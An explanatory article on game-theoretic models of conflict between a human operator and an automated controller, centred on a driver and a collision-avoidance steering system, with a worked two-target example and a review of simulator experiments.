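# Mathematical models of conflict between a human operator and an automated controller

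## Two controllers acting on one machine: the basic model

Many machines take commands from a person and an automated controller at the same time. A lane-keeping system turns a steering wheel that the driver is also holding, an autopilot flies an aircraft whose pilot can intervene, and a worker and a robot arm can carry the same load. Engineers call this shared control when both act on the same task at once. Their inputs usually agree or nearly agree, but sometimes the person, or operator, pushes the machine one way while the controller pushes it another.

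Mathematical models of conflict between a human operator and an automated controller treat the two as decision-makers, each with its own objective and its own input to the same machine. The models draw on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Engineers use them to estimate how hard a driver will resist a steering correction, where the car will end up, and whether their interaction will settle down. Na and Cole, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, also give a commercial reason for such models. Manufacturers develop automatic collision avoidance largely through experiments with test drivers, which take time and money. A model that predicted the driver's reaction would let them compare designs while changes are still cheap.

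### State, inputs, costs and authority

The state of a machine is the set of numbers that, together with all future inputs, suffices to predict its behaviour. For a car these might be its sideways position and speed, the direction in which it points and the rate at which that direction changes. The inputs are whatever the two parties do to the machine: steering angles, forces, torques. Write x for the state, u₁ for the operator's input and u₂ for the controller's. An equation of motion gives the rate of change of x in terms of all three. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, use a common simple version for a driver and an automated steering system:

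dx/dt = Ax + B(u₁ + u₂) + disturbances

The matrix A describes how the vehicle moves if nobody steers, and B describes how it responds to steering. The two inputs affect the motion only through their sum, so equal and opposite inputs cancel, however large they are, and the vehicle moves as if neither controller were steering.

Each party also has a target, which is the state it steers towards, and a cost function, a formula that scores an outcome for that party (lower is better). The usual formula is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared effort. The designer writes down the automated controller's cost function, but the person's is a hypothesis, though one with some support. Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, cite work in neuroscience in which people who met unfamiliar forces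 adapted their own force, stiffness and path in ways that reduced a sum of error and effort. Jarrassé and colleagues point out that the mathematics can describe such behaviour even though it may be partly automatic and sometimes unconscious.

Control authority is how far a party's input can determine what the machine does, including any right or power to override the other party. Where the two inputs blend, Wang and colleagues write the command that reaches the vehicle as λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂, where u₁ is the driver's input, u₂ is the automation's, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The driver alone steers at λ = 1, and the automation alone steers at λ = 0. A rule that sets λ is an arbitration rule. For controls that only one party holds at a time, Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, grade authority by strength. A party with access can use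 the control, a party with pre-emptability can take it from the other whenever it needs to, and a party with a control guarantee cannot be pre-empted once it holds the control. When one party gains authority, the other always loses some. If both can pre-empt, each can take the control back from the other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais regard as inefficient and possibly dangerous.

With a single party, these ingredients make an ordinary optimal control problem, which is to find the input that minimises the cost, given the equation of motion. When there is a second party with its own cost function, the state depends on both inputs, so the operator's best u₁ depends on u₂ and the controller's best u₂ depends on u₁. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, observed that it is then unclear what a "solution" is, and that one has to say what property a solution should have before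 looking for it. If the two parties have identical cost functions and the same information, however, they can minimise their common cost as if they were one.

The mathematics for this model was developed for other problems. Rufus Isaacs began the study of differential games, in which the players' inputs drive a shared state through equations of motion, in 1954. He and his successors dealt mostly with pursuit and evasion, and with zero-sum games, where one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so the players have no common interest. *Nonzero-sum differential games* (Starr and Ho, 1969) removed this restriction and let each player have a separate cost function. Starr's motive was to understand economic competition. *Dynamic noncooperative game theory* (Basar and Olsder, 1999), the second edition of a 1982 textbook, codified the field, and Na and Cole take several of their definitions from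 it. A driver and a steering controller need the nonzero-sum theory because, although their target paths may differ, effort adds to both their cost functions and neither benefits from a crash.

### When two inputs conflict

*What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines a conflict as a situation in which one party's action tends to take the system to a state Sa and the other's tends to take it to a different state Sb. This can happen when nothing is broken and each party is following a plan that makes sense by itself. The definition also requires that the incoherent actions or their consequences matter, for instance for the mission or for safety.

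They distinguish conflicts by what lies behind them, and illustrate each with an aircraft.

- **Logical conflict (opposed goals).** The aircraft is at 4,000 feet. One party's goal is to climb to 6,000 feet and the other's is to descend to 2,000.
- **Physical conflict (contested resources).** One party is responsible for the climb and the other for the turn. The goals are independent, but both manoeuvres draw on engine thrust, and there may not be enough for the climb rate and the turn rate together.
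- **Knowledge conflict (differing information).** Both parties aim for 5,000 feet. One estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, so one descends while the other climbs.

The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. It may be a trade-off between goals, a better division of the resource, or a correction of somebody's information. Game theory fits the logical kind most directly, and Pizziol and colleagues place it there. A modeller can represent a contested resource as a limit on the inputs. Differing knowledge is harder to model because the standard theory assumes there is none. Starr assumes throughout that each player knows all the parameters of the problem, including the rivals' cost functions, and leaves games without that knowledge to future research.

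### A worked example with two targets

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what the different solutions mean. Let the machine have a single position, x = u₁ + u₂, so that it stays at 0 if nobody acts. The operator's target is +1 and the controller's is −1. Each party's cost is nine times its squared error plus its squared effort:

J₁ = 9(x − 1)² + u₁²

J₂ = 9(x + 1)² + u₂²

Missing the target by one unit therefore adds as much to a party's cost as an effort of three. The game is not zero-sum, although the targets are exact opposites. The two costs add up to 18 + 18x² + u₁² + u₂². Effort by either party adds to this total, so both costs can rise or fall together. The table gives the outcomes under six assumptions about how the parties choose.

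| Assumption | Operator's input | Controller's input | Position | Operator's cost | Controller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts as if alone | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| Only the controller allows for the other | 0.90 | −1.71 | −0.81 | 30.29 | 3.25 |
| Nash equilibrium | 9.00 | −9.00 | 0 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| Operator leads, controller follows | 1.57 | −2.31 | −0.74 | 29.81 | 5.94 |
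| Cooperative solution, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Nash equilibrium, controller's input limited to 2 | 2.70 | −2.00 | 0.70 | 8.10 | 30.01 |

**Acting as if alone.** An operator who ignores the controller assumes x = u₁ and minimises 9(u₁ − 1)² + u₁². Setting the derivative to zero gives 18(u₁ − 1) + 2u₁ = 0, so u₁ = 0.9. The operator expects to reach 0.9, just short of the target, with an objective value of 0.90. The controller makes the mirror-image calculation and applies −0.9. The inputs cancel and the machine does not move, so each party's objective value is 9 for the missed target plus 0.81 for effort, or 9.81 in all. Na and Cole call this arrangement decentralised. They have in mind collision-avoidance systems that compute a steering angle from their own planned path and the vehicle's state, ignoring the driver's steering, and drivers who likewise ignore the system.

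**Best responses.** Suppose now that a party does allow for the other's input. Its best response is the input that minimises its cost, given what the other does. For the operator the derivative condition becomes 18(u₁ + u₂ − 1) + 2u₁ = 0, and for the controller it has the same form with the opposite target, which gives

u₁ = 0.9(1 − u₂) and u₂ = −0.9(1 + u₁).

Each side's best response is to push back with nine tenths of the other side's strength, on top of the 0.9 it would have applied anyway. If only the controller accounts for the other side's push, it answers the operator's 0.9 with −1.71. The position moves to −0.81, most of the way to the controller's target. The controller's cost falls to 3.25 and the operator's rises to 30.29. A party therefore benefits greatly from taking its opponent into account when the opponent does not do the same.

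When both do this, the natural outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of inputs that are best responses to each other. Neither party can lower its cost by changing its own input alone. In symbols, J₁(u₁\*, u₂\*) ≤ J₁(u₁, u₂\*) for every u₁ the operator could choose, and likewise for the controller. Substituting one best response into the other gives u₁ = 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81u₁, or 0.19u₁ = 1.71, so u₁ = 9 and u₂ = −9. The machine still sits at 0. Each party now incurs the same cost of 9 for its missed target, plus 81 for effort.

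Both parties therefore exert ten times the effort, but the position is unchanged. Neither can lower its cost by changing its effort alone. If the operator relaxed from 9 to 0.9 while the controller held at −9, the position would move to −8.1 and the operator's cost would rise to about 746. Starr warns against calling a Nash solution optimal, since all players can almost always do better at the same time, and this example is an extreme case.

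The tenfold rise in effort comes from the weight on error. If the 9 is replaced by a general weight q, a party that acts as if alone exerts q/(1 + q), which never reaches 1, while at the Nash equilibrium it exerts q. When each party allows for the other, effort is therefore multiplied by 1 + q, and the parties who care most about precision waste the most. The position is unchanged because the setup is symmetric. If the controller's weight were 4 instead of 9, the position would be 0.10 with each party acting as if alone and about 0.36 at the equilibrium. Strategic awareness can thus shift the outcome towards the party with the larger weight, but when the weights are equal it only raises effort.

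A real operator may never reach the equilibrium effort of 9. Na and Cole describe the mechanism that leads there, in which a controller is designed to neutralise the driver's steering and the driver turns the wheel further to neutralise the controller. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, doubt that people are rational enough, or know enough about the robot, to reach equilibrium. They describe behaviour by levels instead. A level-0 human ignores the robot, the robot's first policy is a best response to that human, the next human policy is a best response to that robot, and so on. Their human and robot share a single objective function, but the same method works for opposed targets. In the example, the operator's effort from level 0 upwards is 0.9, 1.71, 2.44, 3.10 and 3.69. Each level closes only a tenth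 of the remaining distance to 9, so the effort at level 10 is still about 6.2. A person who reasons two or three steps ahead would push several times harder than one who ignores the controller, but far less hard than the equilibrium predicts. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested their method on simulated humans, so it remains open which level describes real operators.

The equilibrium is still a standard tool. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025), on the return of control from automation to a driver, uses the usual form, in which neither the driver nor the assistance system can do better by changing only its own steering torque.

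If the parties could make a binding agreement, they would choose inputs that minimise a weighted sum of their costs. This cooperative solution is Pareto-optimal (Starr's term is "noninferior"), meaning that no other choice makes one party better off without making the other worse off. With equal weights, the sum is 18 + 18x² + u₁² + u₂², which is smallest when both inputs are zero. The machine stays at 0, as it did at the Nash equilibrium, but each party's cost is 9 instead of 90.

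Such an agreement is fragile because each side can lower its own cost by breaking it. If the controller keeps to zero, the operator's best response is 0.9, which moves the position to 0.9, cuts the operator's cost from 9 to 0.90 and raises the controller's to about 32.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain from mutual restraint but each gains more by defecting alone. The designer of an automated controller can build in restraint through the choice of cost function. To cooperate, the operator must also know the controller's target. Na and Cole suggest that torque in the steering wheel might convey this target to the driver.

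Theory also does not determine which cooperative solution to choose. If the operator's cost has a weight of 0.6 in the sum and the controller's has 0.4, the best position is about 0.19, the operator's cost is 5.84 and the controller's is 12.86. Both parties then push gently in the operator's direction. Every weighting in this example beats the Nash equilibrium for both parties because the equilibrium is so wasteful, but this is not true in general. Starr gives the example of two tenants with separate heaters whose flats exchange heat through a shared wall. If the tenants are identical, the equal-weight agreement saves each of them 7 per cent of the Nash cost. If the first tenant cares only a third as much about a comfortable temperature, equal weights no longer leave both better off than no agreement, so one of them has a reason to refuse. In that case, both benefit only if the first tenant's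 weight is between about 0.64 and 0.71.

Suppose the operator commits to an input first, knowing that the controller will then choose its best response. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, with the operator as leader and the controller as follower. Na and Cole use it to model a driver who knows the collision-avoidance algorithm very well. Substituting the controller's best response into x = u₁ + u₂ gives x = 0.1u₁ − 0.9, so the controller cancels nine tenths of the operator's input. The operator therefore minimises 9(0.1u₁ − 1.9)² + u₁², which gives 2.18u₁ = 3.42 and u₁ ≈ 1.57. The controller's input is then about −2.31, the position settles at about −0.74, and the operator's cost is about 29.8.

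By anticipating the controller's response, the operator gives up most of the ground but avoids two thirds of the Nash cost. The controller does better still, with a cost of 5.94, so each party would rather that the other led. Starr notes that moving first is an advantage in some nonzero-sum games and not in others. It is an advantage in his example of a couple who prefer different events but would rather go together than apart, because whoever first announces a firm choice gets it. Two parties pushing one object in opposite directions have no such wish to coordinate. The operator's commitment must also be binding, because once the controller has applied −2.31, the operator's best response is 2.98 rather than the committed 1.57, and switching to it would restart the escalation.

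All these figures assume that both parties can apply unlimited force. Suppose instead that the controller's input is limited to between −2 and 2. The operator's best response to −2 is 2.7. Without the limit, the controller's best response to 2.7 would be −3.33, so it stays at −2, and (2.7, −2) is the new Nash equilibrium. The position is 0.7. The operator's cost is 8.10, lower even than under the equal-weight agreement, and the controller's is 30.01, a third of its cost with unlimited force. Limiting one party's authority can therefore prevent escalation and lower both parties' costs, but it also lets the other party largely determine the outcome. The cost functions don't show whether that party is right about where the machine should go.

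A limit on inputs also makes the minimax strategy meaningful. In this strategy, a party minimizes the highest cost the other could cause it, which would be infinite if inputs were unlimited. If the controller's input cannot exceed 2, the operator's minimax input is 1, which guarantees a cost of at most 37. Starr finds the approach excessively pessimistic for nonzero-sum games, because the other party has its own aims and is unlikely to choose the most harmful action. Minimax is better suited to safety tests. Na and Cole mention earlier work by Ma and Peng, who looked for a car's worst-case performance by modelling the driver as a disturbance that obstructs the stability controller.

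The same inputs can also arise from a knowledge conflict, even when the two parties agree on the goal. Suppose both aim for position 0, where the machine already is, but the operator believes it is at −1 and the controller estimates that it is at +1. The operator tries to move it up by one unit and the controller tries to move it down by one. If each acts as if alone, they apply 0.9 and −0.9, as before, and the machine does not move. An observer who saw only the inputs could not tell this case from one of opposed goals. Giving both parties the correct position would end this conflict at once, but no amount of information would reconcile a target of +1 with a target of −1.

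### Plans and rules

Real machines move over time, and the parties can revise their inputs as they go. In a differential game, each party's cost accumulates over time, usually as an integral of squared errors and efforts plus a term for the final state. It then matters what the parties know during the game. An open-loop strategy is a schedule of inputs that a party draws up at the start from the initial state, as when a driver turns the wheel in a memorised sequence. A feedback strategy is a rule that gives an input for each current state of the machine, as when a driver steers by watching the road.

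In a deterministic problem with a single player, the best schedule and the best rule give the same result, because following the rule from a given starting point generates the schedule. Starr and Ho (1968), in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, showed that this fails with two players. In their example, each player chooses 0 or 1 at each of two stages. When both commit to schedules, their costs at the Nash equilibrium are 3 and 2. When both can observe the state before the second choice, their costs are 4 and 4, so the extra information leaves both worse off. With feedback, each player knows that the other will do whatever is best at the second stage, regardless of what happened earlier, and this rules out some sequences of choices that a schedule would have bound them to.

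Continuous games work the same way. A small change in the operator's input shifts the state, the controller reacts to the shift according to its rule, and the reaction alters the operator's cost. The operator has to account for that reaction when the controller follows a rule, but not when it follows a fixed schedule. A model of a driver against a controller therefore needs to specify which of the two it assumes, since its predictions will generally depend on that assumption.

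Starr and Ho describe another game in which the players face the same simple choice twice. Neither stage, taken alone, has an outcome that both players would prefer to the equilibrium. Over both stages, however, the equilibrium gives each player a total loss of 8, while a coordinated pair of sequences would give each a loss of only 5. To coordinate this way, one player has to trust the other to pass up an advantage at the last step. Checking a shared-control system moment by moment can therefore miss an avoidable loss that appears only over the whole manoeuvre.

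Most differential games are hard to solve. The great exception is the linear-quadratic game, in which the equation of motion is linear and the costs are quadratic:

dx/dt = Ax + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂

Starr judged the linear-quadratic class to be probably the only non-trivial one in which all these solutions can be computed exactly without difficulty, by solving coupled matrix equations. If the machine and the weights do not change over time and the horizon is long, each party's feedback strategy reduces to a fixed set of gains that multiply the current state. This convenience probably explains much of the popularity of linear-quadratic models in work on shared control, more than any evidence that people steer linearly. Na and Cole also compromise on information. Their driver and controller compute open-loop schedules over a stretch of road ahead, apply only the first input, and recompute the whole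 schedule at the next time step.

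## A driver and a collision-avoidance system steer in opposite directions

A pedestrian runs into the road in front of a car. The car's collision-avoidance system starts a lane change to the left, while the driver swerves to the right. Na and Cole built their 2015 model around this scenario, which is a dynamic version of the two-target conflict in the static example. The scenario is plausible, because drivers in a simulator experiment they cite, by Katzourakis and colleagues, steered against an automatic intervention in a similar way.

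The system in the model uses active front steering, which adds a steering angle to the one the driver sets at the wheel. Sensors detect the obstacle and the road boundaries, and the controller plans a path past the obstacle and adds the angle needed to bring the car onto that path. This fits what Wang and colleagues call indirect shared control, in which the two commands combine after the steering wheel, whereas in direct shared control both parties act on the wheel itself. Na and Cole assume the detection and planning and model only the steering, so their equations include two target paths but not the obstacle.

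### The car, the paths and the costs

The model runs in time steps of a hundredth of a second, numbered k. The state x(k) holds five numbers: the car's sideways velocity, its yaw rate (how fast it is turning), its sideways displacement, its heading, and the running total of its sideways displacement over time. If δ₁ is the driver's steering angle and δ₂ is the controller's, the next state is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁δ₁(k) + B₂δ₂(k)

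The matrices come from a "bicycle" model, which merges each axle's two wheels into one. Speed is constant, and tyre forces stay in the range where they are proportional to slip. Na and Cole also assume that the driver fully knows these dynamics. They consider this reasonable for experts, and perhaps for ordinary drivers with long training on a particular car.

Each party looks ahead over a preview horizon of N steps. In the simulations this is two seconds, or 200 steps, which at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres of road. The driver's target path R₁(k) lists the displacement, accumulated displacement and heading that the driver wants at each of those steps, and R₂(k) does the same for the controller. Write y for the car's displacement, Y for its accumulated displacement and ψ for its heading, with subscripts for each party's targets. The driver's cost function is then

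J₁(k) = Σ [a₁(y − y₁)² + b₁(Y − Y₁)² + c₁(ψ − ψ₁)² + p₁δ₁²]

and the controller's is

J₂(k) = Σ [a₂(y − y₂)² + b₂(Y − Y₂)² + c₂(ψ − ψ₂)² + p₂δ₂²]

where both sums run over the preview horizon. The weights a, b and c express how much a party minds each kind of path error, and p how much it minds steering.

The accumulated error later determines who wins. A party that penalises only the present displacement will tolerate a constant offset if removing it takes too much steering. But the accumulated error grows for as long as the offset lasts, so a party that penalises it steers harder and harder until the offset is gone.

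### Solving for the Nash strategy

To choose a steering angle now, each party has to predict where the car will be over the next two seconds. Applying the vehicle equation twice gives

x(k+2) = A²x(k) + AB₁δ₁(k) + B₁δ₁(k+1) + AB₂δ₂(k) + B₂δ₂(k+1)

and so on up to the horizon. Let U₁ be the driver's whole schedule of 200 steering angles and U₂ the controller's. Stacking the predictions gives the path that the driver expects the car to take:

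Z₁ = Ψ₁x + Θ₁U₁ + Ω₁U₂

The first term is the path with nobody steering, the second is the effect of the driver's schedule, and the third is the effect of the controller's. The driver's cost is a sum of squares in U₁, so finding the best schedule for a given U₂ is a least-squares problem with one solution:

U₁ = G₁s₁ + L₁U₂

s₁ stands for the current state together with the driver's target path. The first term is what the driver would do alone, and the second corrects for the controller. The gain in the second term is L₁ = −(Θ₁ᵀW₁Θ₁ + p₁I)⁻¹Θ₁ᵀW₁Ω₁, where W₁ holds the driver's error weights. The minus sign means the driver steers to undo the controller's effect on the path, though never completely while the model penalizes steering. The controller's best response has the same form, U₂ = G₂s₂ + L₂U₁.

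Putting the second response into the first gives

U₁ = G₁s₁ + L₁(G₂s₂ + L₂U₁)

and collecting the terms in U₁ gives the driver's Nash schedule:

U₁ = (I − L₁L₂)⁻¹(G₁s₁ + L₁G₂s₂)

The algebra is the same as in the static example, with matrices in place of the two numbers. The calculation solves directly for the pair of schedules at which neither party would add any more steering, without stepping through the back-and-forth escalation that Na and Cole describe.

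Each party applies only the first of its 200 angles before planning again, a procedure called the receding-horizon step. Because the matrices never change, the modeller can compute the first row of the solution in advance, and the driver's strategy reduces to a fixed set of gains that multiply x, R₁ and R₂. The resulting rule reacts to the current state, although each plan takes no account of later states. A true closed-loop game would give a rule of the same form with different gains. According to *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, the closed-loop Nash approach has become common in vehicle control.

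Repeated planning over a moving horizon is called model predictive control. In distributed model predictive control, several controllers each solve their own part of the problem. The method comes from the process industries, where a chemical plant may have many linked reactors. Na and Cole also solve their games with linear-quadratic dynamic optimisation, which treats the vehicle equation as a constraint, attaches a Lagrange multiplier to it, and produces coupled matrix equations called Riccati equations. In *Application of Open-Loop Stackelberg Equilibrium to Modeling a Driver's Interaction* (2017), they found that the two methods give identical gains for the game in which the driver leads, and that the distributed method needs far less computing time.

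### A driver who leads, and two parties who cooperate

A driver who leads, in the Stackelberg sense, allows for the rule that produces the controller's steering. In the equations, such a driver puts the controller's best response into the prediction before minimising anything:

Z₁ = Ψ₁x + Ω₁G₂s₂ + (Θ₁ + Ω₁L₂)U₁

In the Nash game the driver treats U₂ as fixed, and each extra degree of steering moves the predicted path by Θ₁. A driver who acts as leader expects the controller to cancel part of that degree, so the effect is only Θ₁ + Ω₁L₂. Because the penalty for steering is the same, the leader stops adding steering sooner.

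The receding horizon is slightly inconsistent with this idea. The driver, as leader, assumes that the controller will respond to a two-second schedule, but drops that schedule after its first step. The modelled driver therefore repeats the leader's reasoning a hundred times a second without making a binding commitment.

In the cooperative version, each party counts both path errors but only its own steering effort. If E₁ and E₂ are the weighted path errors and S₁ and S₂ the weighted steering efforts, the driver minimises E₁ + E₂ + S₁ and the controller minimises E₁ + E₂ + S₂. This gives the same schedules as minimising the total J₁ + J₂. The driver's schedule cannot alter S₂ once the controller's schedule is given, so adding S₂ to the driver's cost would not change the driver's choice. The solution is therefore Pareto-optimal, with equal weight on the two parties' costs.

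These are three of the four "paradigms" that Na and Cole compare. In the fourth, the decentralised paradigm, the driver and the controller ignore each other. Na and Cole place Isermann and colleagues' collision-avoidance system in this paradigm. They suggest that Anderson and colleagues' hazard-avoidance controller, which compensates for the driver's steering, may prompt a Nash or Stackelberg response from the driver.

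All four paradigms assume that each party knows the vehicle's dynamics and current state, as well as its own target path. They differ in what else each party needs to know.

| Paradigm | What the driver must know about the controller | What the controller must know about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nash | Its target path and cost weights, which determine its planned steering | The driver's target path and cost weights |
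| Stackelberg, driver leads | Its target path and the rule by which it responds | The driver's planned steering, or the path and weights behind it |
| Cooperative | Its target path and cost weights, and that it counts the driver's path errors too | The same about the driver |

In the Nash paradigm, each party needs to know the other's target path. Na and Cole first describe the parties as tracking each other's steering, and reserve the exchange of target paths for the cooperative paradigm. But a best response depends on the other party's steering over the whole preview horizon, and the current steering angle is not enough to predict the next two seconds. The driver has to work out the controller's future steering from its target path, which is why R₂ appears in the driver's final rule. Na and Cole accept this requirement in their conclusions and apply it to all three game-theoretic paradigms.

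### The simulated swerve

Na and Cole simulated a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), using the measured properties of an Opel Signum, a family car of 1,840 kilograms. The two target paths are lane changes of the same shape in opposite directions. The controller has a weight of 0.06 on displacement and none on accumulated error or heading. These values are meant to let it follow its path reasonably well while the driver can still override it. The driver and the controller each have a weight of 1 on steering. Only the driver's error weights vary, across four sets.

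| Driver's weights | Decentralised | Nash | Driver leads | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | Controller's path | Controller's path | Controller's path | Controller's path, with both steering |
| Displacement 0.06, same as the controller | Down the middle | Down the middle | Nearer the controller's path | Down the middle, no steering |
| Displacement 0.3 | Nearer the driver's path, large error | Nearer the driver's path | Nearer the controller's path than under Nash | Nearer the driver's path |
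| Displacement 0.06, accumulated error 0.00006 | Driver's path | Close to the driver's path | Driver's path | Driver's path |

With equal weights, the decentralised and Nash cars follow the same central line, but the driver and the collision-avoidance system steer much harder under Nash. The steering-angle axes extend to 75 degrees either way for the decentralised paradigm, 150 degrees for Nash and Stackelberg, and 5 degrees for the cooperative paradigm. Each axis covers all four sets of weights, so these limits are only a rough guide to the size of the steering angles, but they differ in the direction that the static example predicts.

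Large steering angles that cancel are dangerous because the car goes straight until one party lets go, and then the other's angle acts alone. With this car's steering ratio and tyre data, an unopposed 100 degrees at the steering wheel would require a sideways acceleration of about 0.9 g in a steady turn. This is near the limit for a car on dry tarmac and well outside the linear range in which the model is valid. The cost functions do not account for this danger because they are based on the assumption that both parties keep steering.

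The leader does poorly because it predicts that the car will respond sluggishly. A driver who leads with the same weights as the controller ends up nearer the controller's target path than their own, and would need larger weights just to stay midway between the two. As in the static example, leading is a disadvantage only when the follower has its own target. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) describes a different leader–follower design, in which the automation adopts the driver's intended path and helps carry out the manoeuvre. Leading does not disadvantage the driver in that design because the automation has no competing target.

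The driver prevails in every paradigm because the driver's model penalises accumulated error, although the weight on this term is a thousand times smaller than the weight on displacement. The driver keeps adding steering while any offset from the driver's target path remains. The controller's designers left this term out, so the controller allows a lasting offset from its own target path. If both parties penalised accumulated error, at least one party's accumulated error would always be growing. When each steers as if alone, their steering angles would then grow in opposite directions until one party reached a physical limit.

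Two cooperating parties follow one compromise path because a weighted sum of squared distances from two targets equals, apart from constants, the squared distance from their weighted average. With equal weights and mirror-image targets, the average is the straight line ahead, and neither party needs to steer. With weights of 0.3 for the driver and 0.06 for the controller, it lies two thirds of the way from the middle to the driver's path. A driver with no preference helps follow the controller's path, and the two apply identical steering angles.

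The pedestrian, however, is straight ahead. In the scenario that motivates the model, either swerve might avoid the collision, but the compromise between them would not. The symmetrical case is useful for studying how the parties interact, which was Na and Cole's purpose, but it would be dangerous as a guide to design. A cost function that included the pedestrian would be low on each side and high in the middle, and two cooperating parties would then agree on a side. Such a function is not quadratic, so the matrix solution would no longer apply. The alternative is to keep the quadratic cost and add constraints. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* mentions a lane-changing design that does this with control barrier functions, which are conditions that keep the state inside a permitted set.

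Cooperation removes the steering that driver and controller waste on cancelling each other, but it can also add steering that serves both. Na and Cole (2019), in *Modelling of a Human Driver's Interaction with Vehicle Automated Steering*, returned to the cooperative game in two numerical studies, without human subjects. A driver with a cooperative strategy steered more strongly than one with a Nash strategy, and the car returned to straight driving sooner after a lane change. The driver could also follow the target path more closely by giving more weight to personal interest within the shared goal. One possible reason for the added steering appears in the 2015 simulation, where the indifferent driver does nothing under Nash but shares the work once the controller's errors count as a common concern.

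### Tests with drivers

The first experimental evidence on whether people steer as the simulation's assumptions imply comes from Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*. Six drivers sat in a fixed-base simulator, whose cab does not move, while an automated controller intervened in the steering. Na and Cole recorded the steering-wheel angles and then chose the cost weights that made the Nash strategy best match them. With those weights, the strategy captured the trend of the drivers' steering and of the car's sideways motion, and it did better than the classic driver model, which leaves out the controller's strategy.

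The comparison looks less one-sided when each driver is considered separately. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, Na and Cole (2022) fitted the Nash model and a conventional optimal-control model to six drivers and compared the fitting errors statistically. The Nash model was significantly better for three drivers, and the two models performed equally well for the other three. Those three may have ignored the controller, or they may have taken it into account in a way that could not be detected from the data. The results still provide some support for the Nash model, because the conventional model was not better for any driver.

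Na, Cole and Li (2022) then compared two models that both have the properties of a Nash equilibrium but make different assumptions about how drivers steer. Six drivers responded to lane changes that an automated controller made in a fixed-base simulator. Both models followed the trend of the steering equally well, so the experiment did not favour either set of assumptions. Both fitted less well for two drivers whose steering overshot and oscillated. Adding a model of the arm's nerves and muscles improved the fit. Some of the error may therefore come from the basic model's assumption that a driver's arms can set a steering angle instantly, rather than from its use of game theory.

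Each of the three experiments had six drivers and much the same design, so it would be unwise to count them as eighteen independent cases. *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, with thirty drivers in a series of simulator experiments. The earlier models take the driver's target path as given, whereas Guo and colleagues start from the driver's perception of danger. They define a "potential injury risk", which combines how severe the injuries from a crash would be with how the risk falls off over distance, and use it to build a field of perceived risk around each driver that differs from one driver to the next. This field feeds into a Nash game between driver and automation, so the model can represent changes in what drivers plan as well as in how they steer.

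The combined model had the lowest prediction errors of the models Guo and colleagues compared, and it captured differences between individuals. This is useful because two drivers who see different dangers may choose different paths even if they are equally willing to steer against the system. A model with a fixed target path would have to explain that difference through the cost weights. However, the combined model adds both a better account of perception and a game, and its overall accuracy alone does not show how much each contributes to the improvement.

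### What a good fit shows

In these experiments, the modeller does not know the drivers' cost weights beforehand and chooses them by fitting the model's steering to the measured steering. A good match shows that the Nash strategy can produce steering like the driver's with some set of weights, but not that the driver was solving a game.

In the static example, suppose the operator applies 0.9 and the controller −1.71. An operator with a weight of 9 who ignores the controller would produce this, and so would an operator with a weight of about 0.5 who plays the Nash equilibrium. A single observation cannot distinguish a stubborn person who disregards the machine from a fairly relaxed one who anticipates it. A record of steering over time contains far more information, which narrows the choice, but the same steering can still be explained by the operator caring more or anticipating more. More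 generally, several cost functions can lead to the same behaviour.

Refitting a model's parameters to each trial can make the model look more accurate than it is, as related work without game theory shows. In *Identification and validation of a driver steering control model*, Nash and Cole (2019) tested a model of drivers' senses and steering on five people. (This Nash is an engineer at Cambridge, not the mathematician after whom the equilibrium is named.) The model accounted for 98 per cent of the variance when each trial had its own parameters, and for 93 per cent with one fixed set. The second figure is more informative, and it was still high. The corresponding test of the Nash-equilibrium steering model would be to fit a driver's weights in one situation and predict the same driver's steering in another.

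The best new situation would change the controller but not the driver's own task, because the two models then make different predictions. A conventional driver responds to the road and to the car's motion, so a change in the controller's plan has no effect until the car starts to move differently. A Nash driver's rule includes the controller's target path for the next two seconds, so that driver should begin to compensate while the car is still on course. If people given advance notice of the controller's path steered early, and people without notice did not, this would be much stronger evidence for the game-theoretic model than a smaller fitting error. As a further test, Na and Cole proposed in 2015 installing the controller from each of the four paradigms in a simulator to see how drivers respond to each one.

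### Whether drivers can know the controller's path

The Nash model assumes that the driver knows the path the controller will follow, which is hard to learn in an emergency. The system plans this path only when a collision is imminent and does not show it to the driver, who has to infer it from the car's motion after the intervention has begun, while steering the other way. Someone who met the same manoeuvre repeatedly in a simulator could learn to expect it, but a driver on the road may meet it only once. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how drivers behave after some chance to learn the controller's behaviour than of how a surprised driver reacts in the first second of a real intervention.

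The controller likewise has to predict the driver. Its best response depends on how the driver will steer over the next two seconds. It can measure the steering wheel's present angle but not the driver's intention, so it has to estimate the driver's path and weights. A wrong estimate changes how the two interact. For example, a controller that treats a deliberate swerve as an error will compensate for it, which leads to escalation.

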